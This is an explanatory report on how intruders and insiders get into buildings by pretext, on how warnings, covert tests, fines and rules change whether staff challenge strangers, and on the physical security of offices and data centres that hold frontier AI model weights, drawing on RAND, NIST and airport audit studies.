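The other explanation is that intrusions happen more often than the public record shows, but nobody notices them or the victims keep quiet. Someone who follows another person through a door leaves no entry of his own in the door log. A company that discovers an intrusion has to weigh embarrassment and worried customers against any benefit of going public. The three older cases became public partly because they were hard to miss. One victim had money missing from its accounts, and the other two had staff who had been restrained.

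Published counts can't settle the question. Data Center Knowledge's *Another UK Colo Theft Hobbles* lists a server theft at a Cable & Wireless site in Watford as the fifth equipment theft since October 2006 at London-area colocation data centers, where customers rent space for their machines. The list includes the Verizon robbery, but the Watford theft was a break-in, so the five thefts can't all be counted as successful pretexts. The count also leaves out failed attempts and intruders who took nothing, and it doesn't give the number of centers at risk.

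Criminal records are usually organized by offense rather than by how the offender got in. The Verizon case was a robbery, the Gardner case was a theft, and the charge against Alfozan concerns intercepting conversations. A researcher looking for entry by deception would have to read the individual case files.

The absence of any known theft of weights by this route is also weak evidence that none has happened, unless AI companies are good at detecting theft and willing to disclose it. If each theft had a 5 percent chance of becoming public, there would be a 36 percent chance that the public had heard of none after 20 thefts (0.95²⁰). If each had a 50 percent chance, the chance that the public had heard of none would fall to about 3 percent after five thefts.

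Both explanations are probably right, for different kinds of intruder. Owners notice when money, servers or paintings disappear, and they usually call the police. The shortage of well-known cases is therefore some evidence that thieves seldom use elaborate pretexts to steal such things from guarded buildings. It is much weaker evidence about spies, who can copy what they want and leave the original. But the lack of reports isn't evidence that spies often enter this way, and there is no positive evidence that they do.

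### Why a state might recruit an insider

A foreign intelligence service can also recruit someone who already works in the target building. An employee has a real badge and a real reason to be there, knows where things are and can wait for a quiet day. If the allegations against Alfozan are true, he had been at the company for more than a year when he planted the recorder. An outsider would have had to get past reception repeatedly to pass the same conference room nearly a dozen times in a month.

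Ordinary criminals have found insiders useful too. Finextra reports that a group stole more than £1 million with help from bank staff, without anyone having to impersonate an engineer. That was nearly as much as the false engineer's gang took from Barclays in April 2013. The insiders bore part of the risk, and a court sentenced one employee to three years and another to nine months.

Recruiting employees has its own risks for a state. The person approached may report it, and a recruit who is caught may confess. Employees are also easier to identify than strangers, because the company has their names, photographs and door records. OpenAI said that after finding the device, it worked out which employee had planted it. A fake repairman might have left only a camera image and a false name, and could have been out of the country before anyone found the device behind the television.

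A patient state would probably prefer an insider for repeated access, and an outsider for a single visit when it has nobody inside. The alleged bugging fits the preference for insiders, but one disputed case can't show what states generally do.

Insiders and impostors can also work together. In the 2006 robbery of the Securitas cash depot in Kent, England, some of the robbers dressed as police, and an inside man secretly filmed the building and described its security procedures, according to Dawn. The gang kidnapped the manager and his family and, according to Kent Police, forced him to give them access to the depot. They stole about £53 million. Checking the fake officers' identities would not have removed the threat to the manager's family, and the inside man had already passed every check at the door.

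## What makes staff challenge strangers more often, and what does it cost?

Warning employees makes them noticeably more likely to refuse a stranger's request, but the effect may wear off within weeks. Repeated covert tests seem to help for longer, although the main evidence for this, from American airports around 2000, is hard to interpret. Both methods take time and reduce goodwill, and encouraging people to be suspicious also raises the question of whom they will suspect.

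### A warning before the stranger comes

The best experiment on warnings comes from the University of Twente. In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, Bullee, Montoya and colleagues (2015) sent 31 "offenders" to the offices of 118 employees. Each followed a script asking the employee to hand over the office key. The employee could have exposed the request as false by calling whoever issues the keys.

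The researchers had warned about half of the employees, chosen at random. Of those warned, 37.0 percent surrendered their keys, compared with 62.5 percent of the others. The warning consisted of a leaflet and what *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, a paper on a later experiment by Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, calls a subtle reminder. In the later experiment, the leaflet used stories to explain how scammers work, how to recognize them and what to do. The reminder was a card holder printed with the words "Beware of scams. Verify all requests. Report all incidents."

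The warning was randomly assigned, so cautious people were about equally likely to be in either group, and the warning probably caused most of the difference. The size of the difference is less certain. The percentages are consistent with 20 of 54 warned employees and 40 of 64 others, a gap of about 25 percentage points with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 8 to 43.

In a later summary published by CREST, one of the researchers reports that 59 percent of employees without training gave a stranger their key, rather than 62.5 percent. The figure for employees with training is the same, at 37 percent. With either figure for untrained employees, the warning cut compliance by roughly two-fifths.

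About half of the offenders also claimed some kind of authority, which made no significant difference. A scripted claim is much weaker than a badge and a gun, which may be why this result seems to conflict with the experiments on uniforms and with the success of GAO's false police officers. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect, because with about 59 employees on each side, a difference of less than about 18 percentage points would not have been significant.

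The experiment measured only whether employees refused a direct request, so a warning might do less to make them challenge a stranger in a corridor who asks for nothing.

### How quickly warnings wear off

In the telephone experiment, four students called 48 academic staff in one Twente building, told them their computers were sending spam, and asked them to download a program to fix it. Staff could have discovered that the story was false by calling the university's IT department on its usual number. Some of the staff had received the leaflet and card holder one week earlier, some two weeks earlier, and some not at all.

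Twelve of the 26 people in the unwarned group installed the program (46 percent), as did one of the 11 people warned a week earlier (9 percent) and six of the 11 warned two weeks earlier (55 percent). On these figures, the warning greatly reduced installations after one week but had no benefit after two.

The groups are too small to support a firm conclusion. Using a chi-squared test, Bullée and colleagues report that the one-week group differed significantly from both others. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups better, gives a p-value of about 0.06 for both differences, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold. The researchers also assigned the warning to whole departments, and the staff came from only nine research groups, so a few unusually careful groups could have affected the result.

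Another problem is that the researchers counted anyone who could not recall the material as unwarned. They planned to warn two-thirds of the 48 staff, which would have left about 16 unwarned, so perhaps ten of the 26 counted as unwarned had received a leaflet and ignored or forgotten it. Leaving them out of the warned groups makes the warning look more effective than it was, because an employer who sends everyone a leaflet also has to rely on the people who never read it.

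The result after two weeks is more surprising because everyone in that group remembered the leaflet. They knew about scams and still followed the caller's instructions. Bullée and colleagues suggest that the leaflet may have been too abstract to come to mind during a real call, or that readers thought scams happened to other people.

Other skills fade more slowly. The same paper cites research in which people spotted fraudulent emails about as well seven days after training as they had at first, and two studies in which nurses and medical students lost some of their resuscitation knowledge or skill over ten weeks. A gradual decline over a month or two would fit these results better than a sudden collapse in the second week. CREST nevertheless reports that the benefit disappeared in both the key and telephone experiments when more time passed between the warning and the attack.

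If that is right, the usual annual security course achieves very little. If a warning cuts compliance from 62.5 to 37 percent for two weeks and then stops working, giving it once a year lowers the year's average compliance to only 61.5 percent. Giving it every month lowers the average to about 51 percent, assuming it works as well the twelfth time as the first.

CREST warns that repeating the same message is ineffective and may even be counterproductive, and recommends regular training with new approaches and materials. It also recommends training people when they join, because young, recently hired staff were the most vulnerable in a separate experiment with fraudulent emails. That finding may not apply to strangers at a door.

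Even alarm after a catastrophe may fade. In *Statement Before the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States*, Kenneth Mead (2003), then the US Transportation Department's inspector general, cautioned the commission investigating the September 11 attacks that vigilance can weaken over time. This was his judgment rather than a measurement, but he had spent years auditing airports where employees were supposed to stay alert.

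### Repeated tests at American airports

In an airport's secure areas, such as the tarmac where aircraft park, everyone has to display an airport badge, and employees are supposed to challenge anyone without one. *Aviation Security* (Stefani, 2000) describes how Mead's office tested this at eight major airports between December 1998 and April 1999. Its testers got into secure areas in 117 of 173 attempts (68 percent).

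The testers also boarded aircraft 117 times. This equals the number of entries only by coincidence, because some entries led to no aircraft and others to several. Passengers were already on board 18 of the aircraft, and in 12 cases the testers were seated and ready for departure when the test ended.

Stefani, who ran the office's audits, concluded that most of the entries that led to an aircraft would have failed if employees had done their jobs by making sure doors closed behind them, challenging people who followed them, and controlling vehicle gates and the routes through cargo buildings. The testimony gives no separate success rate for piggybacking, so it doesn't show how often an employee noticed a tester and let them in anyway.

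The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulated airport security at the time, then ran three rounds of its own tests. Federal investigators ran another round after the September 11 attacks.

| Period | Testers | Airports | What counted as success | Success rate by attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1998 to April 1999 | Inspector general | 8 | Entering a secure area | 68% |
| Spring 1999 | FAA | 79 | Entering a secure area | 56% |
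| December 1999 to January 2000 | FAA | 10 | Entering a secure area unchallenged | 40% |
| February to March 2000 | FAA | 83 | Entering a secure area unchallenged | 31% |
| November 2001 to February 2002 | Federal investigators | 32 | Reaching the tarmac or boarding an aircraft | 48% |

The 68 and 31 percent in the first four rows, recorded a little over a year apart, are not directly comparable because different people ran the tests at different airports. Smida (2000), a trade magazine article in *Access Control*, makes a similar comparison, reporting that the inspector general's testers got in 68 percent of the time in one audit and 32 percent in the next. But the 32 percent was an interim result from the FAA's tests at 80 airports, as Stefani had told a House subcommittee that March.

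A fairer comparison uses only the FAA's results, which fell from 56 percent at 79 airports to 31 percent at 83. This is still a large improvement, but the measure may have changed. The earlier figure counts entries, while the later ones count entries "without being challenged", so a tester who got through a door and was then questioned by an employee could be included in the earlier count but not the later one.

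The FAA also had an interest in showing progress, since the auditors had criticized its oversight. It described its spring 1999 results as "strikingly" different from the inspector general's, because in 96 percent of its tests no tester spent three minutes or more on an aircraft unchallenged. The inspector general's testers did not have to stay on board for any set time, and some of their tests, such as driving through a vehicle gate, could not have led to an aircraft. When Stefani's office reviewed the FAA's data, it found that the two agencies got into secure areas at similar rates. The number of aircraft boarded can't show a trend either, because the FAA changed its rules for boarding in every round.

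Some of the improvement may have had little to do with employees. At one airport, employees kept letting testers through even after the 1999 tests. The FAA demanded that the airport fix the problem, so it posted guards at the doors, who controlled access effectively.

Even at a 31 percent success rate, an intruder who made five independent attempts would have an 84 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

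The later record doesn't show whether the improvement lasted. In *Covert Testing of Access Controls to Airport Secure Areas* (2019), the Homeland Security Department's inspector general again found vulnerabilities at various access points, but the government keeps the test results secret. The report's six recommendations covered training, procedures and new technology.

### Fines for employees

Both rounds of testimony in 2000 argued that tests alone would not motivate employees and that employees should be held personally accountable for lapses. Until then, the FAA had generally penalized only airport operators and expected them to correct their staff. In July 2001 the FAA issued a rule that let it fine individuals up to $1,100. Burbank's airport authority had asked for fines of up to $10,000. ALEAN, a network of airport police agencies, called the proposed rule "superficial and impractical,"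 and the FAA conceded that it would not solve every problem of individual compliance.

The rule was aimed mainly at people who interfere with or bypass security systems. The FAA's example is an employee who bypasses an access control and gets onto an aircraft. Failing to question a stranger is much less clear-cut, so the rule may have given staff little new reason to challenge strangers.

The last row of the table shows the later result. CNN's *Government Memo Reports Airport Security Failures* (2002) reports that, according to a classified memo, investigators reached the tarmac or boarded an aircraft in 48 percent of their tests. That is worse than the FAA's 31 percent but better than the inspector general's 68 percent. The inspector general's figure is probably the better comparison, because the president had ordered that office to carry out undercover audits in November 2001.

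But the new rule was only one of several changes. *Status of Airline Security After September 11, 2001* (Mead, 2001) reports that the FAA had made airports reduce the number of ways into secure areas, and staff across the country were on alert. The testers may also have been better. The deputy transportation secretary told CNN that the department had picked the smartest people it could find and trained them "very aggressively." We therefore can't tell from the 48 percent figure whether the prospect of a fine made employees more careful. Even with that prospect and the alarm after September 11, testers still got in about half the time.

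A fine that employees rarely pay is a weak deterrent. If one lapse in 1,000 leads to the maximum penalty, a lapse costs $1.10 on average, and few people would start an awkward conversation to avoid that. Frequent tests would raise the average cost, but they would also give employees a reason to hide mistakes. Someone who holds a door and realizes a minute later that the stranger had no badge should call security at once, but is less likely to call if it means admitting to a punishable lapse. An employer can reduce this problem by promising not to punish anyone who reports a lapse promptly.

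Penalizing employees also assumes that they are the ones at fault. *Airport Access Control*, the inspector general's 1999 audit of several major airports, faulted employees, but also airports and airlines for failing to carry out their own procedures, and the FAA for its oversight and policies.

In September 2001, Mead told senators in *Actions Needed to Improve Aviation Security* that tests and fines were "not the only answer." He wanted training to teach employees their role, why it mattered, how their employer would judge their performance, and what would happen if they failed. Smida reports that Stefani found interactive courses with tests and discussion at some airports, but at another she talked to employees who had just watched a training video in their second language and wasn't sure how much they had understood.

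### Rewards for a proper challenge

According to Smida, managers at one large airport sent people known as "Bogus Bobs" around the airport to see whether employees would challenge them. Employees who did so properly received $25, and those who didn't were penalized with a written report.

The article gives no results for the program, but there is good reason to think it could work. Real intruders are so rare that employees seldom see a challenge stop one, but an employee approached by ten testers in a year can get regular practice, and each challenge can end with thanks and $25. Because any stranger without a badge might be a Bob, it is also easier to speak up without implying that the stranger is a criminal.

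A company with 500 employees that tested each person four times a year would run 2,000 tests. If every employee passed every time, the rewards would cost $50,000. A tester who managed 20 tests a day would need 100 working days, which would probably cost at least as much. Employees will also learn to recognize regular testers and may describe them to colleagues. The pass rate will then rise even though nobody has become better at stopping real intruders, so the company has to keep changing the testers.

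If staff are rewarded only for catching testers, they may focus on strangers who look like testers. Rewarding the correct procedure, such as politely walking a real visitor to reception, avoids some of this.

### Making a challenge ordinary

Employers can also make challenges less awkward, rather than pay staff to overcome the awkwardness. A rule that everyone must use their own card at every door, even when walking with a colleague, helps because asking someone to use their card no longer implies anything about them. An employee who lets the door close on someone can blame the rule. If everyone follows the rule, it also leaves a complete record of who entered.

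Requiring all employees to use their own cards takes little time. If 1,000 employees each go through a door four times a day, and using their own card takes three extra seconds, the company loses about 830 hours a year, less than half of one employee's working time. The social awkwardness is harder to measure. Letting a door close on a colleague who is carrying two cups of coffee feels hostile, and people will break the rule if they have to do that every day. A door with enough room to step aside, or a reader that works without a free hand, might improve compliance more than another reminder.

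An employee who questions 500 unfamiliar people a year for 20 seconds each spends nearly three hours doing so. Visible badges reduce this sharply, because staff need to question only people without one. If only 2 percent have no badge on display, each employee needs to question just ten people a year. But staff won't question an intruder with a convincing false badge, so badges suit corridors better than the entrance to a restricted room.

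Many employers teach staff to start by offering a stranger help, such as asking if they are looking for someone and then walking them to reception. This lets an employee act on a suspicion without voicing it. A genuine visitor gets directions, and the employee doesn't have to decide whether the stranger is lying, because the receptionist can check. But a phrase alone may not be enough. When Schlund and colleagues gave people words for refusing a request, compliance barely fell. An offer of help may be easier to say than a refusal, so it is worth testing, but this doesn't show that it works.

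Managers can undo any progress in getting staff to challenge strangers. If a junior employee stops a director and gets an angry answer, neither that employee nor the colleagues who hear about it will stop a director again. A director who shows a badge and thanks the employee in front of others encourages staff to keep challenging people, and this takes almost no effort. Impostors like to seem important, so senior people who expect an exemption also make the impostors' story more believable.

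The UK's National Protective Security Authority, the government body that advises organizations on physical security, uses similar ideas in its guidance on staff behavior. It tells employers to explain why a behavior matters, show staff how to do it, shape the workplace to support it, encourage it and evaluate the result. Evaluation is the easiest step to neglect. Offers of help, card rules and good examples from managers all seem sensible, but none appears to have been tested in a published trial as careful as the one with the office keys.

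### Whom employees choose to challenge

When staff challenge only people who seem out of place, they rely on their own idea of who belongs. In a mostly white, mostly male office, they may question Black colleagues and women far more often than anyone else. In October 2018, a white woman in St. Louis blocked the entrance of an apartment building and demanded that a Black man prove he lived there. He did, and his video of the encounter spread widely. She was doing roughly what a campaign against piggybacking asks people to do, but many viewers concluded that she had challenged him because of his race.

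Little research has measured racial bias in whom staff challenge at office doors. The closest evidence comes from officials who decide whom to stop or search. In 2000, GAO reported that among women who were US citizens, US Customs inspectors were nine times as likely to x-ray Black women as white women after a pat-down, yet the x-rays were less than half as likely to find contraband on the Black women. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops across the United States* (Pierson et al., 2020) found that Black drivers made up a smaller share of the people police stopped after dark, when a driver's race is harder to see.

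Customs inspectors and police officers showed these patterns despite having training, rules and supervisors. Employees with a vague instruction to look out for suspicious people have less to restrain them. But they may know many of the people they meet, and they can ask a question without searching or detaining anyone. The size of the bias in offices is therefore uncertain, but an employer should expect some.

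Selective challenges also weaken security, because intruders can exploit them. In a hypothetical office, staff challenge 40 percent of strangers who look unlike most employees and 10 percent of those who look like them. If the two groups are the same size, the average is 25 percent. But an organization that can choose whom to send will send someone who fits in, and that person has only a 10 percent chance of being challenged. Challenging everyone at a 25 percent rate would take no more effort and would make that intruder two and a half times as likely to be challenged.

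The usual response is therefore to challenge everyone by the same rule. That rule should depend on something visible, such as whether the person has a badge on display, and leave the employee no discretion.

Staff may still apply a uniform rule unequally. They will exempt people they assume they have seen before, and that assumption can depend on race, age or dress. An employer can check by sending testers of different backgrounds who dress and behave the same way, and comparing how often staff challenge each of them. Detecting anything but a large difference would take many tests. If the true rates were 40 and 25 percent, for example, the employer would need about 150 tests with each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap.

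### Deceiving staff in order to test them

Employees can't agree to a covert test beforehand. Some will feel humiliated when they learn that a friendly visitor was a tester. Others may stop trusting the security department, which depends on them to report what they see. A test can also frighten people who believe the threat is real.

In the telephone experiment, the Twente researchers left out professors, secretaries and support staff to limit disruption. Once an employee reported that the program was installed, the caller explained that the call was an experiment and asked why they had installed it. This kept the deception short and gave the researchers more than a success rate. They also asked everyone to keep the experiment secret from colleagues, which protected the results but left people unable to talk about an uncomfortable experience.

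Tests in guarded places can be physically dangerous. ALEAN told the FAA that it was unsafe for armed officers to run through terminals in response to a test, and Tucson's airport warned against raising false alarms. The airlines' trade association wanted 24 hours' written notice of inspections. The FAA refused because some inspections work only as a surprise, but it said it allowed unannounced entries only under tightly controlled conditions. The testers were trained to avoid hazards and carried credentials they could show as soon as anyone challenged them. The FAA also warned that unauthorized "testing" could break the new rule, since it can distract police from real threats and put the tester in the path of a taxiing aircraft.

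How much harm a test does depends largely on what the employer does with the names of the staff tested. A company can measure how often staff challenge strangers by counting only the tests and the challenges. It can publish these counts for each building or floor without identifying anyone, and look first for causes of failure such as a door that closes too slowly. If it uses names to fine or discipline people, employees may be punished for ordinary politeness. It can instead use names only to thank employees who made a proper challenge, and report failures as totals.

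## What could an intruder reach where frontier model weights are held?

How much an AI company should spend on testing and training its staff depends partly on what an intruder could reach. In the offices, they would mostly find people, screens and meeting rooms. The weights are usually in data centers, behind further barriers. Someone who talks their way past an office receptionist is therefore much more likely to obtain a research idea or a password, or to plant a recorder, than to steal a frontier model.

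### Four kinds of site

| Site | Who comes and goes | What is there | What one unauthorized visit could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company offices | Employees, job candidates, guests, cleaners, couriers | Researchers, laptops, notes, sometimes copies of weights | Conversations, screens, whiteboards, passwords |
| The company's own data center | Technicians, guards, equipment suppliers, power and cooling contractors | Weights, copies saved during training, training data | The machines that store or run the model, if the visitor gets as far as the machine room |
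| Rented space in a shared data center | The same people, plus the landlord's staff and other customers | Much the same, inside a locked room or cage | The outside of the cage, and shared power and cabling |
| A data center under construction | Workers from many firms, delivery drivers, inspectors | Plans and equipment, but no weights yet | The layout, and a chance to hide a device or tamper with equipment |

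Offices admit strangers all day, and cleaners and maintenance workers enter rooms that ordinary visitors never see. The research organization RAND (2024) notes that these workers' jobs need not involve computers. It mentions intruders who posed as overnight janitors at a Japanese bank in London and installed devices that recorded keystrokes. A guard with the cleaning company's list of that night's staff could have exposed them.

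Weights can end up in offices too. In *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk published by the AI safety group FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, though this would probably become less common. For anything beyond the most basic security, RAND recommends keeping weights only on servers, which would prevent an office intruder from getting them directly from a stolen laptop. RAND also warns that security teams can't protect copies they don't know about, such as a forgotten backup or a researcher's temporary file.

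Fewer people need to enter a company's own data center, but they come often. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, says that hardware in these centers fails daily and sometimes hourly. Software can work around many of the faults, but someone eventually has to replace the parts. A stranger carrying a spare part looks ordinary there, so the guard has to check the work order.

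In a shared data center, the landlord controls the front door and the AI company controls the door of its own cage. Another customer's technician may be in the corridor outside the cage legitimately, so the AI company's staff can't treat a stranger there as a warning sign. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* covers only training centers with one owner and one tenant, and warns that other kinds of ownership and use make the problem much more complex. Some developers also let customers run a model on the customers' own machines, where the security of the developer's weights depends partly on the customer's receptionist.

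An intruder who gets into a data center during construction could hide a device in a wall, and it may still be there when the weights arrive. The workforce changes constantly, and the permanent locks and cameras may not be working yet. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that companies are building these centers at an unprecedented rate, which leaves less time to check who is on site. Spies have used building work as a pretext before. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2004 Australian intelligence agents posed as aid workers renovating government offices in East Timor and planted listening devices in the cabinet room. Checking each worker with their employer can expose an impostor, and searching the finished rooms before moving in can uncover hidden devices.

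### How RAND rates physical access

RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 "attack vectors", or ways to get closer to stealing weights. Seven of them involve unauthorized physical access. RAND asked security and AI experts how likely five classes of attacker were to succeed at each.

The weakest of RAND's five classes of attacker is an amateur with a few days and $1,000. The second is a lone professional with several weeks and $10,000. The third includes criminal groups with about ten professionals, several months and $1 million, as well as insiders, who have less money but already have access. The fourth is a standard operation by a leading intelligence service, with about 100 people, a year and $10 million. The fifth is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

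| Physical route | Amateur | Lone professional | Criminal group or insider | State, standard | State, top priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to sensitive systems | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Planting portable devices | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% | 60–80% | 60–80% |
| Reaching company devices elsewhere, such as at home | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
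| Defeating electronic locks, alarms or cameras | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Breaking into protected hardware | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Armed break-in | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Military takeover | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% |

Pretexting belongs in the first row because RAND's description of direct access includes impersonating employees, clients and service workers. RAND treats a route as feasible for a class of attacker if its score is above the lowest band. By that standard, criminal groups, insiders and states can get direct access, while amateurs and lone professionals probably can't. All five classes can plant a portable device.

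RAND's 20 percent ceiling for amateurs is not directly comparable with the tests in which students and investigators succeeded about half the time. RAND counts an attempt as a success only if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, and it gives a lower score if such attackers would be unwilling to take the risk. Dimkov's students faced no risk of jail, and their task was to take a laptop from a desk.

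The scores for criminals and insiders each describe the most capable attacker in the class, so the 40 to 60 percent for direct access may be the score of an employee with a working badge. An outside gang could score lower. RAND also assumes that the target is an average technology company with only basic security, so a well-defended data center should resist intruders better than the table suggests. The experts' answers about physical access varied widely, and the percentages are rough judgments rather than measurements.

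Entering a site in person is usually riskier than attacking over a network, but RAND points out that where entry is easy, a capable adversary can anonymously hire local criminals and take almost no risk itself.

### Ideas, passwords and hidden devices

Weights are files that a company can keep on a small number of servers, but the methods that produced them are harder to contain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who also work at RAND, call these methods "algorithmic insights" and define them as techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. An insight may be in code, on a whiteboard and in the memory of everyone who worked on it.

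The researchers consulted 20 experts, who were mostly concerned about people rather than machines. Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The experts' example was the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights, six of which are specific to insights. These include reading someone's screen in person, placing a recorder inside a building, and steering a conversation so that an employee reveals information.

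Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a developer whose methods are a year out of date needs about 2.8 times as much computing power for the same result (2^(12/8)). A rival that far behind could avoid the extra computing by stealing a year's worth of ideas, though one office visit is unlikely to reveal that many.

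Seeing something confidential in an office is easy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which testers at 46 companies in eight countries tried to pick up sensitive information just by looking. They succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and about half took less than 15 minutes. The experiment doesn't show that a visitor to an AI company would learn anything useful about its models, because the visitor would have to be in the right room at the right time and understand what they saw.

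A hidden recorder depends less on timing. Suppose researchers discuss their most sensitive work in one room for two hours of a 50-hour week. Someone who passes the room at a random moment has a 4 percent chance of finding the discussion under way, while a recorder that works for four weeks will pick up all eight hours. Recorders can last much longer. The Soviet Union hid one in a carved seal that it gave to the US embassy in Moscow in 1945, and the Americans didn't find it until 1952. In the OpenAI case, staff found the alleged recorder after two days.

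Passwords are also easier to find than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat the 2024 study's figure that 57 percent of employees write passwords on sticky notes. A password alone may be useless at a company that also requires a physical security key to log in. If the password works, the thief can continue from somewhere else, making the office visit the first step of a network attack, as it was at Barclays.

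No published study has compared how often office intruders steal ideas, passwords or weights, or plant a device. The argument that weights are the least likely target to be reached is based on where companies keep them and the barriers around them. That argument fails at a company whose researchers carry weights on their laptops, because a student could easily steal a laptop from an office.

A stolen idea can be at least as serious a loss as stolen weights. Weights give a thief a working model at once. An idea is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but it can improve every model they build afterwards. A criminal gang would probably prefer the weights, while a rival state with its own AI laboratories might gain more from the idea. Some ideas lose their value within weeks because another developer finds or publishes them.

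The main defense that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is to divide sensitive research into compartments, so that each team knows only what it needs. An intruder or a recorder in one meeting room could then pick up information about only one project, but researchers could no longer freely combine ideas from different teams. The experts disagreed about physical measures such as soundproof rooms. Some with backgrounds in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the money, while those from intelligence agencies mostly considered them essential for defending against states.

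### From the machine room to a usable model

An intruder who reached the right machine would not need a truck. The size of a model's weights is roughly the number of parameters, the individual learned numbers, multiplied by the bytes that each one takes up. For a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each:

1,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 1 terabyte

One byte per weight is realistic, since Guo and Tomlinson report that AI chips increasingly use 8-bit numbers. With the older 16-bit formats, the same model would take two terabytes. A drive that holds either amount fits in a pocket. RAND argues that the size of frontier models makes unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent. That is true of copies sent over a network, where a terabyte is conspicuous, but only controlling access to the weights can stop someone from carrying a drive out of the door.

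Companies can combine encryption, locked racks, limits on outgoing data, approval by several people, and hardware that protects data in use. Only that hardware is meant to keep working while an attacker handles a running machine.

Encryption scrambles the stored weights so that nobody can read them without a key. A thief who takes a disk can't read the weights on it if the key is on another system. But encryption alone is not enough against someone with physical access. Anthropic's paper on confidential inference explains that the machine has to decrypt the weights fully to run the model, because methods for computing on encrypted data are not yet practical at this scale. RAND adds that an intruder can leave something behind that captures a key when an authorized person next uses it.

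The other measures rely on locked racks to keep people from touching the machines. The racks also delay an intruder, but this helps only if a guard or an alarm detects him in the meantime. A lock opens for anyone who has the key, so a receptionist who believes a false repair story can let an intruder into the rack by lending it to him. An escort who understands the work order can prevent this by opening only the rack that needs repair.

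Limits on outgoing data slow remote theft. A terabyte takes about 12 days to leave the building at one megabyte per second, and more than three years at ten kilobytes per second. But a busy AI service has to send out a lot of text, and the experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether tight limits are practical. Some thought they would prevent theft with little inconvenience, while others thought them both ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes special buildings with links that carry data in only one direction, but their limited connections and fixed software would make them unsuitable for many ordinary services. None of these measures stops someone who takes the data out on a drive. A person with control of the machine may also be able to switch off a limit that exists only in software, so RAND recommends enforcing it in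 hardware to defend against states.

Requiring several people to approve access to the weights protects against one stolen password or one dishonest employee, but only if every route to the weights goes through the approval system. Someone physically at the machine or staff with emergency access may be able to bypass that system. RAND's experts worried particularly about legal and operations staff who can get at encryption keys in a crisis. An impostor who deceives someone with emergency access may not need anyone else's approval.

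Confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data in use, closes much of the gap that ordinary encryption leaves. The chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read, and the chip must prove that it is running approved software before it receives the key. Anthropic describes the aim as letting another company host a model without being able to see the weights, which would be especially useful in rented space.

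RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, though in mid-2024 it was not yet ready for this use. In the table above, a standard state operation has a 20 to 40 percent chance of breaking into protected hardware, and a top-priority one has a 40 to 60 percent chance. An intruder without a state's resources probably couldn't read the model weights even if he reached the protected hardware.

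### Sabotage and surveillance

An intruder who can't read a model's encrypted weights could still stop the model from working by cutting its power. IAPS warns that states such as China and Russia may try to sabotage AI systems that support military, industrial or infrastructure projects, as well as steal from them.

Guo and Tomlinson note that attacks on power and cooling can shut down an AI service, and that the failure of one machine can halt a weeks-long training run. If a company saves a copy of its progress every hour, an interruption at a random moment destroys only half an hour of work on average, although repairs may take much longer. Because hardware often fails, staff could mistake deliberate damage for an ordinary fault, especially if nobody compares the failure with the record of who was in the room. Tampering with training data could be worse than an outage, since the company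 might unknowingly keep using the damaged model.

Surveillance can be the intruder's goal or preparation for a theft. A recorder in a meeting room may pick up research ideas, but also which employees can approve access to the weights and when they will be away. Those details would make a later pretext more convincing to a guard who doesn't check it independently.

Protecting a company against sabotage can make theft easier. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for more data centers, partly so that the country has spare capacity if one fails. But if each new center holds a copy of the same weights, a thief has more sites to try. If a thief had an independent 2 percent chance of reaching the weights at each site, trying ten sites would give an 18 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

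## What do standards and AI companies require at the door?

Published security standards all restrict rooms that hold model weights to authorized people, but they differ on how to keep everyone else out. The strictest specifies constant escorts for visitors and doors that stop people from following others in. Most let the company choose its own measures, and few require a test of whether a stranger can get past the staff.

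### The general baseline

The usual starting point is NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls. US federal agencies must use it for most of their systems, and private companies may adopt it. Each control is a short instruction, often with a blank for the organization to fill in.

For physical entry, the catalogue requires an organization to keep a list of people allowed into the facility, verify each person's authorization at the entrance, and keep visitor records. The organization must also "escort visitors and control visitor activity," but it decides when this applies, so a company that escorts only visitors to the server room can comply.

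Three stricter controls are available. One limits unescorted access to people with specified clearances or authorizations, another requires vestibules at locations the organization chooses, and the third requires the organization to test the building's physical controls by trying to get past them. None is in NIST's baselines, which are recommended sets of controls for systems of low, moderate and high importance. A company can therefore meet the highest baseline without installing a vestibule or testing whether a stranger can walk in.

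The moderate and high baselines include training in recognizing social engineering, and NIST lists tailgating, pretexting and impersonation among its examples. Each organization chooses how often to repeat the training. If a warning wears off within weeks, as the Twente experiments suggest, an annual course would satisfy the control but do little to stop intruders at the door.

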